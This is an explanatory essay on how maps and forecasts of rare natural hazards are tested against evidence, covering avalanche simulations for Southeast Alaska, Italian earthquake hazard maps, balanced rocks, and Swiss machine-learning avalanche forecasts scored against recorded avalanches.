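Suppose experts mark 10 hectares as hazardous and a simulation marks 14, including 9 of the experts' 10. The two maps together mark 15 hectares, so the score is 9/15, or 0.6. Another simulation marks only 6 hectares, all inside the experts' zone, and also scores 0.6 (6/10). A planner deciding where to require a site study would much prefer the first map, because it misses 1 hectare of the experts' zone while the second misses 4. The score therefore needs to come with the area missed, the area added and the distance by which simulated avalanches stop short or run too far, all of which the referee also requested.

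Even a perfect score would only measure agreement with the experts. Their study of Juneau is the best available, but it is still an estimate of avalanches, most of which have not happened.

### The same method in Switzerland

The method comes from Switzerland, where Bühler and colleagues (2022) applied it to the canton of Grisons, which covers 7,105 square kilometres. They could check their map against the canton's register of past avalanches, a much broader test than a handful of sites. Fischer and colleagues call the Swiss procedure for outlining release areas reliable and carefully validated. Bühler and Marc Christen are co-authors of both studies. Christen founded the company behind RAMMS, a connection disclosed in the preprint.

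How much of that validation carries over to Alaska depends on what the two maps have in common.

| Part of the method | Grisons | Southeast Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Snowfall | Climate records from observations | Weather model on a 4 km grid |
| Drifting snow | Correction to the slab depth | No correction |
| Forest | Includes tree height, crown cover and gaps between trees | Land-cover classes in 30-metre cells |
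| Friction settings | Swiss standard | Swiss standard |
| Past avalanches | Cantonal register | No comprehensive record |

The Swiss results support the general approach of finding steep, open slopes and running a flow model from them. They provide little evidence about the Alaskan snowfall and forest data, which are the inputs most in doubt. The snow may also differ, even though the friction settings are the same. Wolken, Fischer and colleagues (2025) note in *Modeling Modern and Future Avalanches in Southeastern Alaska* that the models were developed and calibrated in Switzerland. One referee pointed out that wet-snow avalanches are common in Southeast Alaska's coastal climate and asked how the simulation allowed for them.

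The team could measure part of this difference in Switzerland by remaking the Grisons map using only inputs as coarse as the Alaskan ones, then checking how much worse it matches the canton's register. This would show how much accuracy the method loses with coarser data, but not how well it works in Alaska's climate.

### A record winter in Juneau

In late December 2025, a storm dropped around four feet (1.2 metres) of snow on Juneau in roughly four days, according to KTOO's *Juneau updates its avalanche messaging as snowstorm smashes local records* (2025). Snow depth at the airport reached 50 inches, breaking the 1949 record of 41 inches. The simulation's historical snowfall data end in 2010, so they don't include this storm. One referee asked whether 1991–2020 would be a better baseline, but that period would also leave it out.

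On 24 March 2026, the state's road agency observed eight natural avalanches between Thane and Mount Juneau. Juneau Empire's *Juneau’s Thane Road reopens as natural avalanche risk has ‘lessened’* (2026) reports that the powder cloud from one of them reached the sea, but its debris stopped short of Thane Road. This is consistent with a map of extreme avalanches that marks the road as hazardous. But the simulation leaves out powder clouds, which in this case went farther than the debris.

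Wind caused these avalanches, which is a bigger problem for the method because the simulation leaves wind out. Ridge winds averaged 50 mph, with gusts of up to 95 mph, and moved large amounts of snow into the avalanche paths. The agency also noted that some of the area's destructive avalanches had come several days into a major wind event. The simulation sets slab depth from three days of snowfall, so it may put too little snow on the slopes that worry the road agency.

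Small avalanches can test the map's release areas, though not its outer hazard boundary. KTOO's *Thane Road reopens after gale winds raise avalanche risk* (2026) reports that many had run in downtown Juneau's known paths during the previous week without damaging infrastructure. Observers could plot where each one started. Any that began outside every release area on the map would count as a miss, even if it didn't run far.

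### A map of the whole road system

Another computer model has since produced a map of avalanche risk along Alaska's entire road system. *Scientists map avalanche risk across Alaska's entire road system* (Soliman, 2026) reports that avalanche experts think the map needs ground-truthing, or checking against evidence in the field. They also think it could be valuable for understanding how climate change affects the hazard.

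Roads are a good place for ground-truthing, since debris on a road rarely goes unnoticed. Agencies also have an older tool to compare with the map. The Avalanche Hazard Index has been in use for more than 30 years and starts from avalanche paths that people already know. Hamre, Hendrikx and colleagues, in *Statewide Application of the Avalanche Hazard Index*, calculated it for 16 Alaskan highways with 292 avalanche paths and 265 miles of exposed road. For each path and type of avalanche, the calculation is:

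W × (Pm + Pw)

Pm is the chance that an avalanche hits a moving vehicle, Pw is the chance that one hits a vehicle waiting in a queue, and W is a weight for how much harm a hit would do. Adding up the results gives the index for the road, which therefore measures risk and not just hazard.

Several of these inputs are matters of judgment. The standard method assumes a 15% chance that a neighbouring path will avalanche onto traffic stopped by the first avalanche. Hamre and colleagues thought this was usually too high and lowered it to 3%, except where a path's history suggested more. They also raised the weights, partly because the standard ones assume a maximum loss of $500,000 in 1989 dollars, while the Alaskan agency's figure was $2,645,000. Their results for eight roads were:

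| Road | Standard index | Revised index | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seward Highway | 212 | 309 | +46% |
| Thompson Pass | 136 | 263 | +93% |
| Atigun Pass | 98 | 131 | +34% |
| Klondike Highway | 86 | 143 | +66% |
| Hatcher Pass | 61 | 55 | −10% |
| Thane Road | 29 | 37 | +28% |
| Pasagashak | 16 | 16 | none |
| Copper River | 11 | 13 | +18% |

The value for Thompson Pass nearly doubles, but only Atigun Pass and the Klondike Highway swap places in the ranking of roads. So the index seems fairly dependable for deciding which road needs attention first, but much less dependable as an absolute measure of risk.

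A high value can also hide who bears the risk. On a quiet road that needs frequent ploughing, plough drivers may bear much of it, so Hamre and colleagues recommend assessing workers' safety separately.

Comparing the index with a simulated map is useful because each can miss hazards that the other shows. The index cannot include a path that nobody has noticed. It also depends on records that are often short and so tend to omit large, rare avalanches. Hamre and colleagues used recorded values only where there were at least 20 years of accurate records, and standard values elsewhere. A simulation needs no records, but it can miss a path that maintenance crews know well.

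A first test of the road map would be to count how many of the 292 known paths it shows reaching the road. Every path left out would be a miss to investigate. Where the map shows an avalanche reaching the road but the index lists no path, the simulation may be wrong, or the hazard may be real but unrecorded. Those stretches need a visit before anyone counts them as false alarms.

Past avalanche control complicates the comparison. Alaska DOT&PF, the state's road agency, uses artillery and other methods to trigger avalanches on the Seward, Richardson and Dalton Highways and on Thane Road. Bringing snow down early can prevent a larger natural avalanche later. If debris has not reached one of these roads for decades, avalanche control may be the reason, and a simulated avalanche that reaches the road may still be possible.

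Large avalanches are especially useful tests of a simulation. In January 2014, an avalanche in Keystone Canyon blocked the only road to Valdez for more than a week and dammed the Lowe River, according to the Alaska Division of Geological & Geophysical Surveys' *Snow Avalanches*. If a simulation cannot reproduce an avalanche of that size at that place, its results are not a good reason to consider the rest of the highway safe.

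Ground-truthing helps least with studying the effects of climate change, the use that the experts found promising. For Southeast Alaska, Fischer and colleagues calculate that avalanches in the frequent scenario reach 4.5% of the land below 40 metres in the historical climate and 3.8% in the projected climate of 2031–2060, which no site visit today can confirm. Some errors, such as a slightly wrong friction setting, may affect both figures similarly and partly cancel in a comparison, but others will not. The projection uses one climate model and one high-emissions scenario, and a warmer climate may also change the type of avalanche. USGS's *Future Changes in Snow Avalanches in Southern Alaska* projects more rain falling on snow in the coming decades, but the simulation covers only dry avalanches.

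### Unobserved valleys and the hardest tests

Fischer and colleagues argue that the comparisons at Juneau and Valdez increase confidence in their results across the whole region. They are partly right. The flow model and the rules for finding release areas are the same everywhere, so a serious fault in either would probably have appeared at the known sites. The map also marks only a small share of the low ground, so it did not match the known sites by shading everything. But the snowfall and forest data differ from valley to valley, so a good estimate at Juneau is little evidence about a fjord 300 km away where no station has measured the snow and nobody has checked the forest labels.

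Most of the known sites are also easy tests, because they are famous for being dangerous. Suppose a sound map would mark such a site 95% of the time and a poor map 80% of the time. Each success then multiplies the odds that the map is sound by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Five successes multiply the odds by only about 2.4, assuming the sites are independent. If surveyors instead choose harder sites, where a sound map would be right 90% of the time and a poor one 50%, five successes multiply the odds by about 19.

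The hardest sites are those where the map depends most on its weakest inputs. Surveyors could start with ground marked safe because it was labeled evergreen. They could look there for narrow strips of alder running down through the spruce, since alder often grows back where avalanches have cleared the forest. Alder also grows back after logging and fire, so they would need to look for broken or scarred trees as well. If they found several such tracks on slopes marked safe, the problem would clearly not be limited to Cordova.

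Old forest can show where the simulated avalanches run too far or too often. The simulation assumes that large avalanches destroy the trees in their path, so a stand of 150-year-old spruce should not exist where the map shows a large avalanche every 30 years. If the chance of an avalanche there were 1 in 30 each year, the probability of none in 150 years would be about 0.6%. One such stand could be a local oddity or a sign that the trees are stronger than the model assumes, but many would mean that the simulation overstates the avalanches' reach or frequency.

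Snowfall needs to be measured at the elevations where avalanches start, on both the windward and sheltered sides of ridges. Haines would be a useful place to do this because the simulation projects that avalanches there will run farther by mid-century, while those around Juneau will generally retreat. The Haines Avalanche Center already supports the mapping project with field monitoring, according to Chilkat Valley News. If snow on the sheltered slopes were regularly much deeper than the simulation's three-day maximum, the hazard areas below them would probably be too small, even where the forest map is perfect.

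## Testing maps of rare events against short records

A visit to an avalanche path can show how far the snow once ran, but usually not whether it runs that far every 150 years or every 300. Checking a return period requires records of events over time, and most places have only a few decades of them.

### One site and forty years

Suppose a map gives a site a return period of 300 years, and the site has 40 years of complete records. The chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ, where T is the return period. Over 40 years, that chance is 12.5% if the map is right and 23.5% if events really come every 150 years on average, so in both cases the record will most likely contain no events.

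The probability of an empty record is 0.875 if the return period is 300 years and 0.765 if it is 150 years, so an empty record multiplies the odds in favour of 300 years by about 1.14. A record with at least one event divides those odds by about 1.9. Neither result should change a road agency's mind much. Ruling out a 150-year return period at the usual 5% level would take about 450 years without an event at the site.

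Short records also limit the data that go into a map. Fischer and colleagues used the heaviest snowfall in 30 years for Alaska because 30 years was the longest record they had. A record of that length has only about a 10% chance of including a 300-year snowfall.

### Pooling a hundred sites

A tester can learn more by pooling records from many sites with the same mapped return period. Among 100 sites mapped at 300 years, the expected number with an event in 40 years is 12.5 if the map is right and 23.5 if the true return period is 150 years. If the sites are independent, the count will fall between about 6 and 19 roughly 95% of the time in the first case, and between about 15 and 32 in the second. These ranges overlap only a little, so 100 independent sites are usually enough to distinguish the two return periods, while a single site is not.

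Neighbouring sites are rarely independent, because one storm can load a whole mountain range with snow and one earthquake shakes every town around it. In an extreme case, the 100 sites lie in five valleys, and all 20 sites in a valley have their events together. If the map is correct, there is then a 51% chance of no events anywhere in 40 years, and otherwise the count is 20, 40 or more. This dependence changes the spread of possible counts but not the expected count, which is still 12.5, because the average of a sum is the same whether or not its parts are independent, as Cito, Vitale and Iervolino (2024) explain in *Territorial exceedance of probabilistic seismic hazard from ShakeMap data*.

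Much weaker dependence also makes the count less informative. If ρ is the average correlation between pairs of sites, the variance of the count is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times its value for N independent sites. For 100 sites and a ρ of only 0.1, this factor is 10.9, so the 100 sites give about as much information as nine independent ones. The standard deviation grows from 3.3 to about 11, as large as the gap between the two expected counts. Adding sites with the same correlation hardly helps, since even a million would give only as much information as ten independent ones. More years of records help, and so do sites in distant regions hit by different storms.

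A tester who ignores spatial dependence will reject sound maps too often. In *The effect of spatial dependence on hazard validation*, Iervolino, Giorgio and Cito (2017) reworked an earlier test of Italian earthquake hazard and showed that allowing for this dependence can change the result.

### Three earthquake maps of Italy

Earthquake hazard maps have the most developed literature on such tests. The maps are calculated by probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, not by a learned model. This method combines estimates of where and how often earthquakes of each size occur with a formula for how strongly each would shake the ground at a given distance. A 475-year map shows the level that shaking at each place should exceed once in 475 years on average, which equals a 10% chance of exceeding it in 50 years. Seismologists call any shaking above the mapped level an exceedance.

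*Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* (Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito, 2023) tested the official Italian map (MPS04), its proposed replacement (MPS19) and a European map (ESHM20). The differences between the maps have contributed to a public dispute over which one building designers should use. At L'Aquila, a city in a high-hazard area, two of the maps can differ by more than 35% for the same return period.

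The team took the 143 recording stations that had run longest, most of them for 40 to 45 years between 1973 and 2019. They counted how often an earthquake shook a station harder than the mapped level, leaving out aftershocks because the maps do too. To find out what count to expect, they simulated 500,000 fifty-year earthquake histories from each map's own assumptions. Nearby stations got correlated shaking in each simulated earthquake, and the team dropped 9% of the simulated recordings to imitate breakdowns. They then discarded the least likely counts, up to a total probability of 5%, and accepted the rest as compatible with the map. The results for peak ground acceleration, the strongest acceleration of the ground, were:

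| Return period | MPS04: observed (accepted) | MPS19: observed (accepted) | ESHM20: observed (accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 46 (76–140) | 55 (75–165) | 48 (76–163) |
| 475 years | 8 (4–19) | 4 (4–22) | 4 (5–21) |
| 975 years | 4 (1–11) | 1 (1–12) | 0 (1–11) |
| 2,475 years | 2 (0–5) | 0 (0–6) | 0 (0–5) |

All three maps failed at 50 years because there were too few exceedances. Iervolino and colleagues ran 36 tests in all, including tests on two other measures of shaking. Ten failed, all because the count was too low, whereas chance alone would produce about two failures. The team suggests that the method of separating main earthquakes from aftershocks may be partly responsible, or that some exceedances are still missing from the records.

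Passing at 2,475 years is much weaker evidence for a map. Together, the stations have about 6,000 years of records, so only two or three exceedances are expected at that level. The accepted range therefore starts at zero, and even a map that greatly overstated the danger could not have failed.

In the 50-year row, dependence between stations widens the accepted range for the official map to 76–140. If the stations were independent, a count averaging about 110 would usually stay between 90 and 130. Only 39 earthquakes caused all the exceedances in the study.

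Iervolino and colleagues conclude that the observations can hardly distinguish the three maps. The maps may still differ in quality, and an engineer in L'Aquila has to choose one. The test applies to Italy as a whole, so it cannot show which map is right for a single city.

Cito and colleagues tested the same maps by estimating the share of Italy's area where shaking exceeded the mapped level, using software that estimates shaking between stations. From 2008 to 2019, shaking exceeded the 475-year level in 0.3% to 0.9% of the area, compared with an expected 2.5%. These estimates are rough. For peak acceleration on the official map, the share is 0.9%, but raising the estimated shaking by one standard deviation increases it to 2.9%, and lowering the shaking by the same amount reduces it to 0.02%.

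### What a large exceedance proves

Public criticism of earthquake maps usually follows a disaster in which the ground shook much harder than the map showed. The earthquakes at Wenchuan in China in 2008, in Haiti in 2010 and off Tohoku in Japan in 2011 all added to this criticism. Some researchers blame the mapping method, while others blame wrong inputs or bad luck.

*A new probabilistic shift away from seismic hazard reality in Italy?* (2014) compares eight Italian maps with observed shaking and favours a "neo-deterministic" method over the probabilistic one. The neo-deterministic maps scored better, but all eight maps differed significantly from the observations.

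Defenders of the probabilistic method reply that a 475-year level was never meant as a maximum, and that a strong earthquake should exceed it near the epicentre. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018) examined how much exceedance is normal by simulating regions where the map was correct by construction. They generated 10,000 shaking histories each for a quiet region and a region with 100 times as many earthquakes. After 50 years in the quiet region, shaking had exceeded the 500-year map's level at an average of 10% of sites, as expected, but the share in individual histories ranged from almost none to 90%.

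Rare large earthquakes cause most of this scatter. Shaking from one earthquake of about magnitude 6 exceeded the mapped level at roughly 12% of sites in the quiet region, but at only 0.24% in the active one, where the mapped levels were already high. As a result, a map of the quiet region could understate the hazard by 93% or overstate it by 200%, and 50 years of records would not reveal the error. In the active region, errors from about −20% to +30% were undetectable, and Vanneste and colleagues consider even that range too optimistic.

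The defenders therefore seem right that one large exceedance is weak evidence against a map, at least in a quiet region. It becomes stronger evidence if it exposes a wrong input. The Tohoku earthquake broke a much longer fault than the mapmakers had allowed for, and their assumption was wrong regardless of how many exceedances the map should have had.

### Centuries of written reports

Old reports of cracked walls and fallen chimneys can extend the record far beyond the first instruments. Seismologists convert each report to an intensity, a grade on a scale of effects on people and buildings. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, brought together comparisons from five places:

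| Place | Years of reports | Return period of map | Sites expected to exceed it | Sites that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 162 | 475 | 29% | 6% |
| Nepal | 379 | 475 | 55% | 7% |
| France | 507 | 475 | 66% | 34% |
| Japan | 510 | 475 | 66% | 27% |
| Italy | 1,008 | 2,500 | 33% | 3% |

Any one of these shortfalls could be luck. The 46,502 observations in the Californian dataset, for example, come from only 62 earthquakes, according to Temblor's *Earthquake hazard maps may overestimate shaking dangers*. But if the maps were unbiased, shaking in each place would be about equally likely to fall above or below the mapped level, and all five places would fall below it only about 3% of the time.

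Much of the gap came from how the maps were compared with the reports. The maps give acceleration or velocity, which researchers have to convert to intensity first. The usual equations work well for average shaking but overestimate the intensity of unusually strong shaking, which matters most at long return periods. Correcting this in California closed 40% to 70% of the gap. Allowing for small earthquakes missing from the old reports closed another 10% to 15%.

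Salditch and colleagues find no evidence of a systematic fault in the mapping method. That conclusion is plausible for the historical comparisons, but the Italian stations measured acceleration directly, so the conversion cannot explain why they still recorded too few exceedances at 50 years.

### Rocks that should have fallen

Designers of nuclear power stations and large dams may need to know the level of shaking that is exceeded at a site once in 10,000 years on average. No written record is long enough to check that level, but precariously balanced rocks, which are boulders that stand loose on a pedestal, can help. If one has kept its present shape and position for 20,000 years, the site has probably not had shaking strong enough to topple it in that time.

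Testing an earthquake hazard map against a balanced rock requires knowing how long the rock has stood in its present shape and its fragility, which is the chance that a given level of shaking would topple it. Combining the fragility with the mapped frequency of each level of shaking gives a toppling rate, λ. The chance of the rock surviving t years is then e^(−λt). If that chance is tiny for the rock's age and the rock is still standing, the map's hazard estimate is probably too high.

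In *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*, Rood, Rood and colleagues (2020) applied the test to seven rocks near the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California. The rocks took their present shape as neighbouring blocks fell away and exposed fresh surfaces to cosmic rays, which slowly produce the isotope beryllium-10. The amount of beryllium-10 in 31 samples indicated an age of 21,000 years, plus or minus 2,400. The team then removed every version of the hazard model that gave the most fragile rock less than a 5% chance of surviving that long, which ruled out versions in which it would topple more often than about once in 7,000 years. This lowered the estimate of 10,000-year shaking by 27%, from 1.02 to 0.74 times the acceleration of gravity (g), and narrowed its range of uncertainty by 49%.

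The rock's fragility was much less certain than its age. The team's best estimate gave the rock an even chance of toppling at 0.45 g, but plausible values ran from 0.27 to 0.74 g. The team also gave all seven rocks the same age. In contrast, *Evaluation of seismic hazard models with fragile geologic features* (Stirling, Oskin and colleagues, 2021) describes a workshop where participants discussed letting the ages vary.

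A standing rock sets only an upper limit on past shaking, so this test can lower a hazard estimate but never raise it, and a map that understates the danger will pass. Choosing the most fragile survivor also biases the result, because it ignores the rocks that have fallen, and nobody knows how many did. If 100 equally fragile rocks once stood in an area and each had a 5% chance of surviving, about five would still be there, and a geologist who tested one of them could reject a correct map.

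The mismatch was larger at Lovejoy Buttes, 15 km from the San Andreas fault. In *San Andreas fault earthquake hazard model validation using probabilistic analysis*, Rood, Stafford and Rood (2024) used five rocks at the site to cut the 10,000-year hazard estimate by 65%. In Cano Bordajandi's *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for LA*, Anna Rood cautions that a gap this large raises questions about how well scientists understand earthquakes.

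The explanation may sometimes be local. Rico reports that researchers who studied balanced rocks in the San Bernardino Mountains think interaction between two faults weakened the shaking nearby. If so, the rocks give a reliable upper limit on past shaking at their own hillside but could mislead planners about a town elsewhere along the fault.

### Tree damage and flood deposits

Trees can extend an avalanche record by a century or more. An avalanche that hits a tree without killing it may scar the trunk, tilt it or break off the top, and the tree's later growth rings show the injury. A researcher can often date the damage to a single winter by counting the rings. Wind, falling rocks and creeping snow cause similar injuries, so one damaged tree is weak evidence of an avalanche. The evidence is much stronger when many trees along the same path have injuries from the same winter.

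The tree record also has gaps. A large avalanche can destroy the trees that recorded earlier ones, and a small one may leave no marks. If avalanches reach a point every 150 years on average and the trees preserve signs of 60% of them, the return period estimated from the rings will be 250 years.

Floods leave layers of sand and silt on ledges, in caves and on lake beds. A layer on a ledge shows that the water once rose at least that high. Converting the height to a discharge requires knowing the shape of the channel at the time, and the river may since have cut deeper or filled its bed. Radiocarbon dates can be off by decades or more, and a flood can bury wood that was already old, which makes the flood look older than it was. Later floods may wash the layer away.

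For these reasons, deposits are more useful for counting floods above a high ledge than for listing every flood. Even if the count is complete, three floods in 1,000 years are compatible with a return period of about 110 to 1,600 years.

### Past events in a changing climate

A longer record reduces the effect of chance, but its early years may come from a different climate. This matters little for earthquakes, but it can cause a correct map of flood or avalanche risk to fail the test.

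Suppose the yearly chance of an event at each of the 100 sites rose steadily from 1 in 300 to 1 in 150 over the 40 years of records. About 18 sites should have had an event. A map that gives a return period of 150 years is correct for today, but a tester who assumes a constant climate will expect 23.5 sites with events and may decide that the map overstates the danger. Under the same assumption, the old 300-year map gives an expected count of 12.5, which is too low by about as much.

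Pooling can also hide local changes. If avalanches run farther around Haines but less far around Juneau, as Fischer and colleagues project, a count for all of Southeast Alaska might stay the same while the danger rose in some valleys and fell in others.

Old events remain useful if the tester checks the physical model separately from the estimated frequency of the weather. For a flood in 1950, the tester runs the model with the rain, river channel, dams and forest of that time and compares the result with the recorded water levels. A good match is evidence that the model converts rain into flooding correctly. Estimates of how often such rain will fall in 2050 depend on a climate projection, which records of past floods cannot test directly.

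## Scoring daily avalanche forecasts against recorded avalanches

A daily avalanche forecast can be tested every day of the winter, while a 300-year map may have to wait decades for an informative event. Swiss researchers have used these daily results to compare machine-learning models with human forecasters, first by measuring how often the two agree and then by scoring both against recorded avalanches.

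### From weather stations to a danger map

The Swiss system starts by running SNOWPACK, a physical simulation of how snow layers form and change, at 147 automatic weather stations, 142 of them in the Alps. Most of the stations are at about the elevation where avalanches start, and few are below 1,700 metres.

For current conditions, SNOWPACK uses the stations' measurements. To forecast a day ahead, it continues from the latest simulation using output from a weather model with a 1 km grid. Each run covers flat ground and four simulated 38-degree slopes facing north, east, south and west.

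The result is far too detailed for a forecaster to read in full every afternoon, so three machine-learning models condense it. All three cover only dry snow.

| Model | Learned from | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Danger-level model | 20 years of weather, simulated snow layers and danger levels | Probability of each danger level from 1 to 4 |
| Instability model | Field tests of how easily a block of snow slides | Probability that a layer is weak enough for a person to trigger |
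| Natural-avalanche model | Recorded avalanches near weather stations | Probability of at least one natural avalanche of size 2 or larger |

The danger-level model is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Its developers trained one version on the published danger levels and another on levels that experts had later corrected. The first version erred on the side of caution, as the forecasters had. The forecasters chose the second version for live use.

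The instability model checks every simulated layer and identifies the least stable one. The much simpler natural-avalanche model combines an estimate from the past day's new snow (weighted 25%), one from the past three days' new snow (25%) and one from the instability model (50%).

These predictions apply only at the stations. To fill in the map between them, the software estimates how the prediction changes with elevation, then interpolates the remaining differences between stations, a method called regression kriging. Two north-facing slopes at the same height and a kilometre apart therefore get almost the same value, even if one is a gully full of drifted snow and the other is a windswept rib. Frank Techel, a forecaster and researcher, told Hartl (2025) in an interview for *World of Science*, a column on a freeriding website, that the interpolation ignores local terrain beyond elevation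 and slope direction. Techel and colleagues also stress that it gives regional patterns, not predictions for single slopes.

### The live trial of 2020–21

The danger-level model first ran live in the winter of 2020–21. *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model* (Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues, 2025) compared its predictions with the official bulletin on 138 days. One forecaster monitored the model, but the team did not use it to prepare the bulletin. The comparison excludes later winters because all the forecasters could see the model's output by then.

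For each region, the bulletin names the elevations and slope directions where the danger is greatest. In those areas, the model matched the bulletin's danger level 70% of the time, ranging from 66% for flat ground to 74% for south-facing slopes. Always predicting level 3 would have matched roughly 39% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were by one level, and the model's level was usually lower. On north-facing slopes, it was one level below the bulletin in 21% of cases and one level above in 11%.

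Swiss forecasters also divide each level above 1 into minus, neutral and plus. To compare the model with these sub-levels, the team averaged the four levels, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If the model gives level 3 a probability of 40% and level 4 60%, the average is 3.6, which rounds to 4-minus. The model matched the sub-level only about 30% of the time, but its average error was 0.37 of a level, slightly more than one sub-level.

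At level 4, the model hardly ever matched the bulletin's sub-level. When the bulletin was in the middle of level 4, the two agreed in 0.6% of cases. This is partly because the model averages its trees' predictions, so nearly all the trees must predict level 4 for the result to be close to 4. The developers had also merged level 5 with level 4, so no average could be higher than 4.

Errors earlier in the chain can have the same effect. During a storm at Davos in March 2021, the weather model predicted too little snow. Its daily forecasts totalled 40 cm over three days, compared with 59 cm in a total based partly on measurements. When the danger-level model ran on measured weather instead, its predictions were closer to level 4.

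The model also had trouble with persistent weak layers, which are fragile layers buried in old snow that can stay dangerous for weeks. Its predictions tended to match the bulletin less closely at stations in regions where the bulletin often mentioned this problem. At Davos in February 2021, the model's value fell quickly from 3 to 1.5, while the bulletin's danger level came down gradually over the month.

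In late March, the model's value fell from 2.3 to 2.0 while the bulletin stayed at 3. Either the model lowered the danger too soon or the forecasters waited too long. Some evidence suggests the model was too early. The simulation still contained a layer in which a short crack could spread, and when Pérez-Guillén and colleagues calculated how much each input contributed to the model's predictions, recent snowfall contributed most and measures of snowpack stability contributed little. But forecasters are known to be cautious, and only separate evidence, such as avalanches or stability tests, could show which was right.

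### The event ratio

Techel and colleagues scored the models and the bulletin against avalanches recorded in the three winters from 2022–23 to 2024–25. They used the models' live predictions for noon the next day, made by 15:00, when the forecasters meet. They did not correct errors in these predictions afterwards, so the results reflect how the system worked in practice.

The team collected records of 2,977 natural avalanches of size 2 or larger and 1,223 human-triggered avalanches. The human-triggered group includes smaller avalanches if they caught someone, and 386 avalanches in that group caught at least one person. Some predictions were missing, partly because the natural-avalanche model did not exist in the first winter, so the team could score each model on only 1,960 to 2,660 of the natural avalanches and 1,046 to 1,078 of the human-triggered ones.

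The team had no reliable list of non-events, so it used 709 reference points. Most came from a random draw of 5% of the points on a 1 km grid between 1,600 and 3,000 metres, weighted to match the elevations of recorded avalanches. The team then added points in regions that the draw had missed. The reference points show how often each prediction occurs in avalanche terrain, whether or not an avalanche happened there.

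The event ratio for a class of predictions is:

R = recorded avalanches in the class ÷ reference values in the class

Each of the 709 reference points supplies four values a day, one for each slope direction. The natural-avalanche model had predictions for 299 days, so it has about 800,000 reference values (709 × 4 × 299, which Techel and colleagues round down). With 1,960 recorded avalanches, its overall event ratio is 1,960 ÷ 800,000, or about one avalanche for every 400 reference values (0.0025).

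The relative ratio is the event ratio for one class divided by the overall ratio. In this invented example, there are 100 avalanches and 10,000 reference values:

| Predicted danger | Reference values | Avalanches | Event ratio | Relative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 4,000 | 40 | 0.010 | 1 |
| High | 1,000 | 50 | 0.050 | 5 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 1 |

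The ratio rises fivefold at each step and 25-fold overall. A forecast with no skill would have a relative ratio of about 1 in every class, because avalanches would fall into the classes in the same proportions as the reference values.

Missing records don't change the relative ratios if observers miss the same share of avalanches in every class. If they record only half of all avalanches, for example, every event ratio halves. But if they miss half of the avalanches only in the high class, perhaps because storms hide the slopes, the last relative ratio falls from 5 to 2.5. The forecast then appears to separate dangerous from safe conditions less well than it does.

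The method measures discrimination, not calibration, because the event ratio depends on the number of reference points. Doubling that number would halve every ratio without changing the danger anywhere, so the ratio is not the probability that a slope will avalanche.

Techel and colleagues divided each model's predictions into 20 equal ranges of probability. The event ratio for natural avalanches rose almost without interruption from the lowest range to the highest, increasing 72-fold for the instability model and 266-fold for the natural-avalanche model. The natural-avalanche model's median prediction was 0.04 at the reference points and 0.56 where natural avalanches had occurred.

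### Human forecasts and models compared

The bulletin uses sub-levels and the models give probabilities, so the team had to put both on the same scale. In one comparison, 36% of the bulletin's values at the reference points were level 1. The team therefore put the lowest 36% of the instability model's predictions, those up to 0.32, in the lowest class, and set the other boundaries the same way.

The step between neighbouring classes is the factor by which the event ratio rises from one class to the next. The results for natural avalanches were:

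| Forecast | Median step | Increase from lowest to highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasts | 2.20–2.26 | 1,206–1,274 |
| Natural-avalanche model | 2.07 | between 286 and 1,163 |
| Danger-level model | 2.00 | 1,163 |
| Instability model | 1.63 | 286 |

The forecasters' results are ranges because the team recalculated them for the days on which each model had predictions. There are ten classes (level 1 and three sub-levels each for levels 2, 3 and 4), so nine steps, each an increase by a factor of 2.2, give an overall factor of about 1,200. The instability model's weaker result is unsurprising because it is designed to estimate whether a person could trigger an avalanche. The gap was smaller for human-triggered avalanches, where the median factor per step was 1.53 to 1.67 for the forecasters and 1.46 to 1.48 for the two models tested.

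The median step is probably a better summary than the total increase, which depends entirely on the lowest and highest classes. The ratio in those classes can have a small numerator or denominator, so a few more recorded avalanches at level 1 would sharply reduce the total increase.

Techel and colleagues report that the human lead was statistically significant in most comparisons, though not over the natural-avalanche model for natural avalanches (p = 0.08). These p-values are less convincing than they look because they depend on how many times the team redrew the data. To estimate the effect of chance, the team recalculated the ratios from 100 random redraws, then ran a significance test on the two sets of 100 results. Using 1,000 redraws of the same avalanche data would produce much smaller p-values. Because one storm can release many avalanches, redrawing whole storms would better show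 how much the lead might vary by chance.

Treating the result as a contest between people and computers is a larger problem, because the forecasters could see the models' output while they prepared the bulletin and had field reports that the models lacked. The comparison cannot show whether forecasters working without the models would have done worse than the models or just as well as before.

The study is more useful for deciding whether the models' output alone should replace the existing bulletin, which human forecasters produce with help from the models. By this measure, Switzerland would lose a little discrimination by switching. It might lose more in rare conditions, which contribute few avalanches to a median over three winters.

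Researchers could compare the model and the bulletin more fairly by using the event ratio to score both against avalanches recorded in 2020–21, the only winter when the model ran live without influencing the bulletin. One winter would give a less precise result than three, but the human forecasts would be independent of the model.

The comparison also does not test calibration, because the team sorted the models' predictions into classes by rank. Checking whether avalanches occur in about 10% of the cases given a 10% probability would require continuous records from a fixed set of slopes, including days without avalanches.

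Other researchers can repeat much of the analysis in *Evaluating the predictive performance of human avalanche forecasts and model predictions* because Techel and Schmudlach (2024) published the forecasts, avalanche records and reference points for the first two winters.

### Carrying a regional level to one slope

The bulletin gives a danger level for a region, but an avalanche starts on a particular slope. To score the bulletin, Techel and colleagues used the one-level rule, which Swiss ski tourers have long used to plan trips. A slope within the elevations and directions named in the bulletin gets the published level, and any other slope gets one level lower.

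SLF's *Lawinengefahr* (2026), a bulletin valid until 22 February 2026, gave a danger level of 4-minus with an elevation limit of 1,800 metres. Under the rule, a slope at 2,200 metres facing one of the named directions is rated 4-minus, and a slope at 1,500 metres is rated 3-minus.

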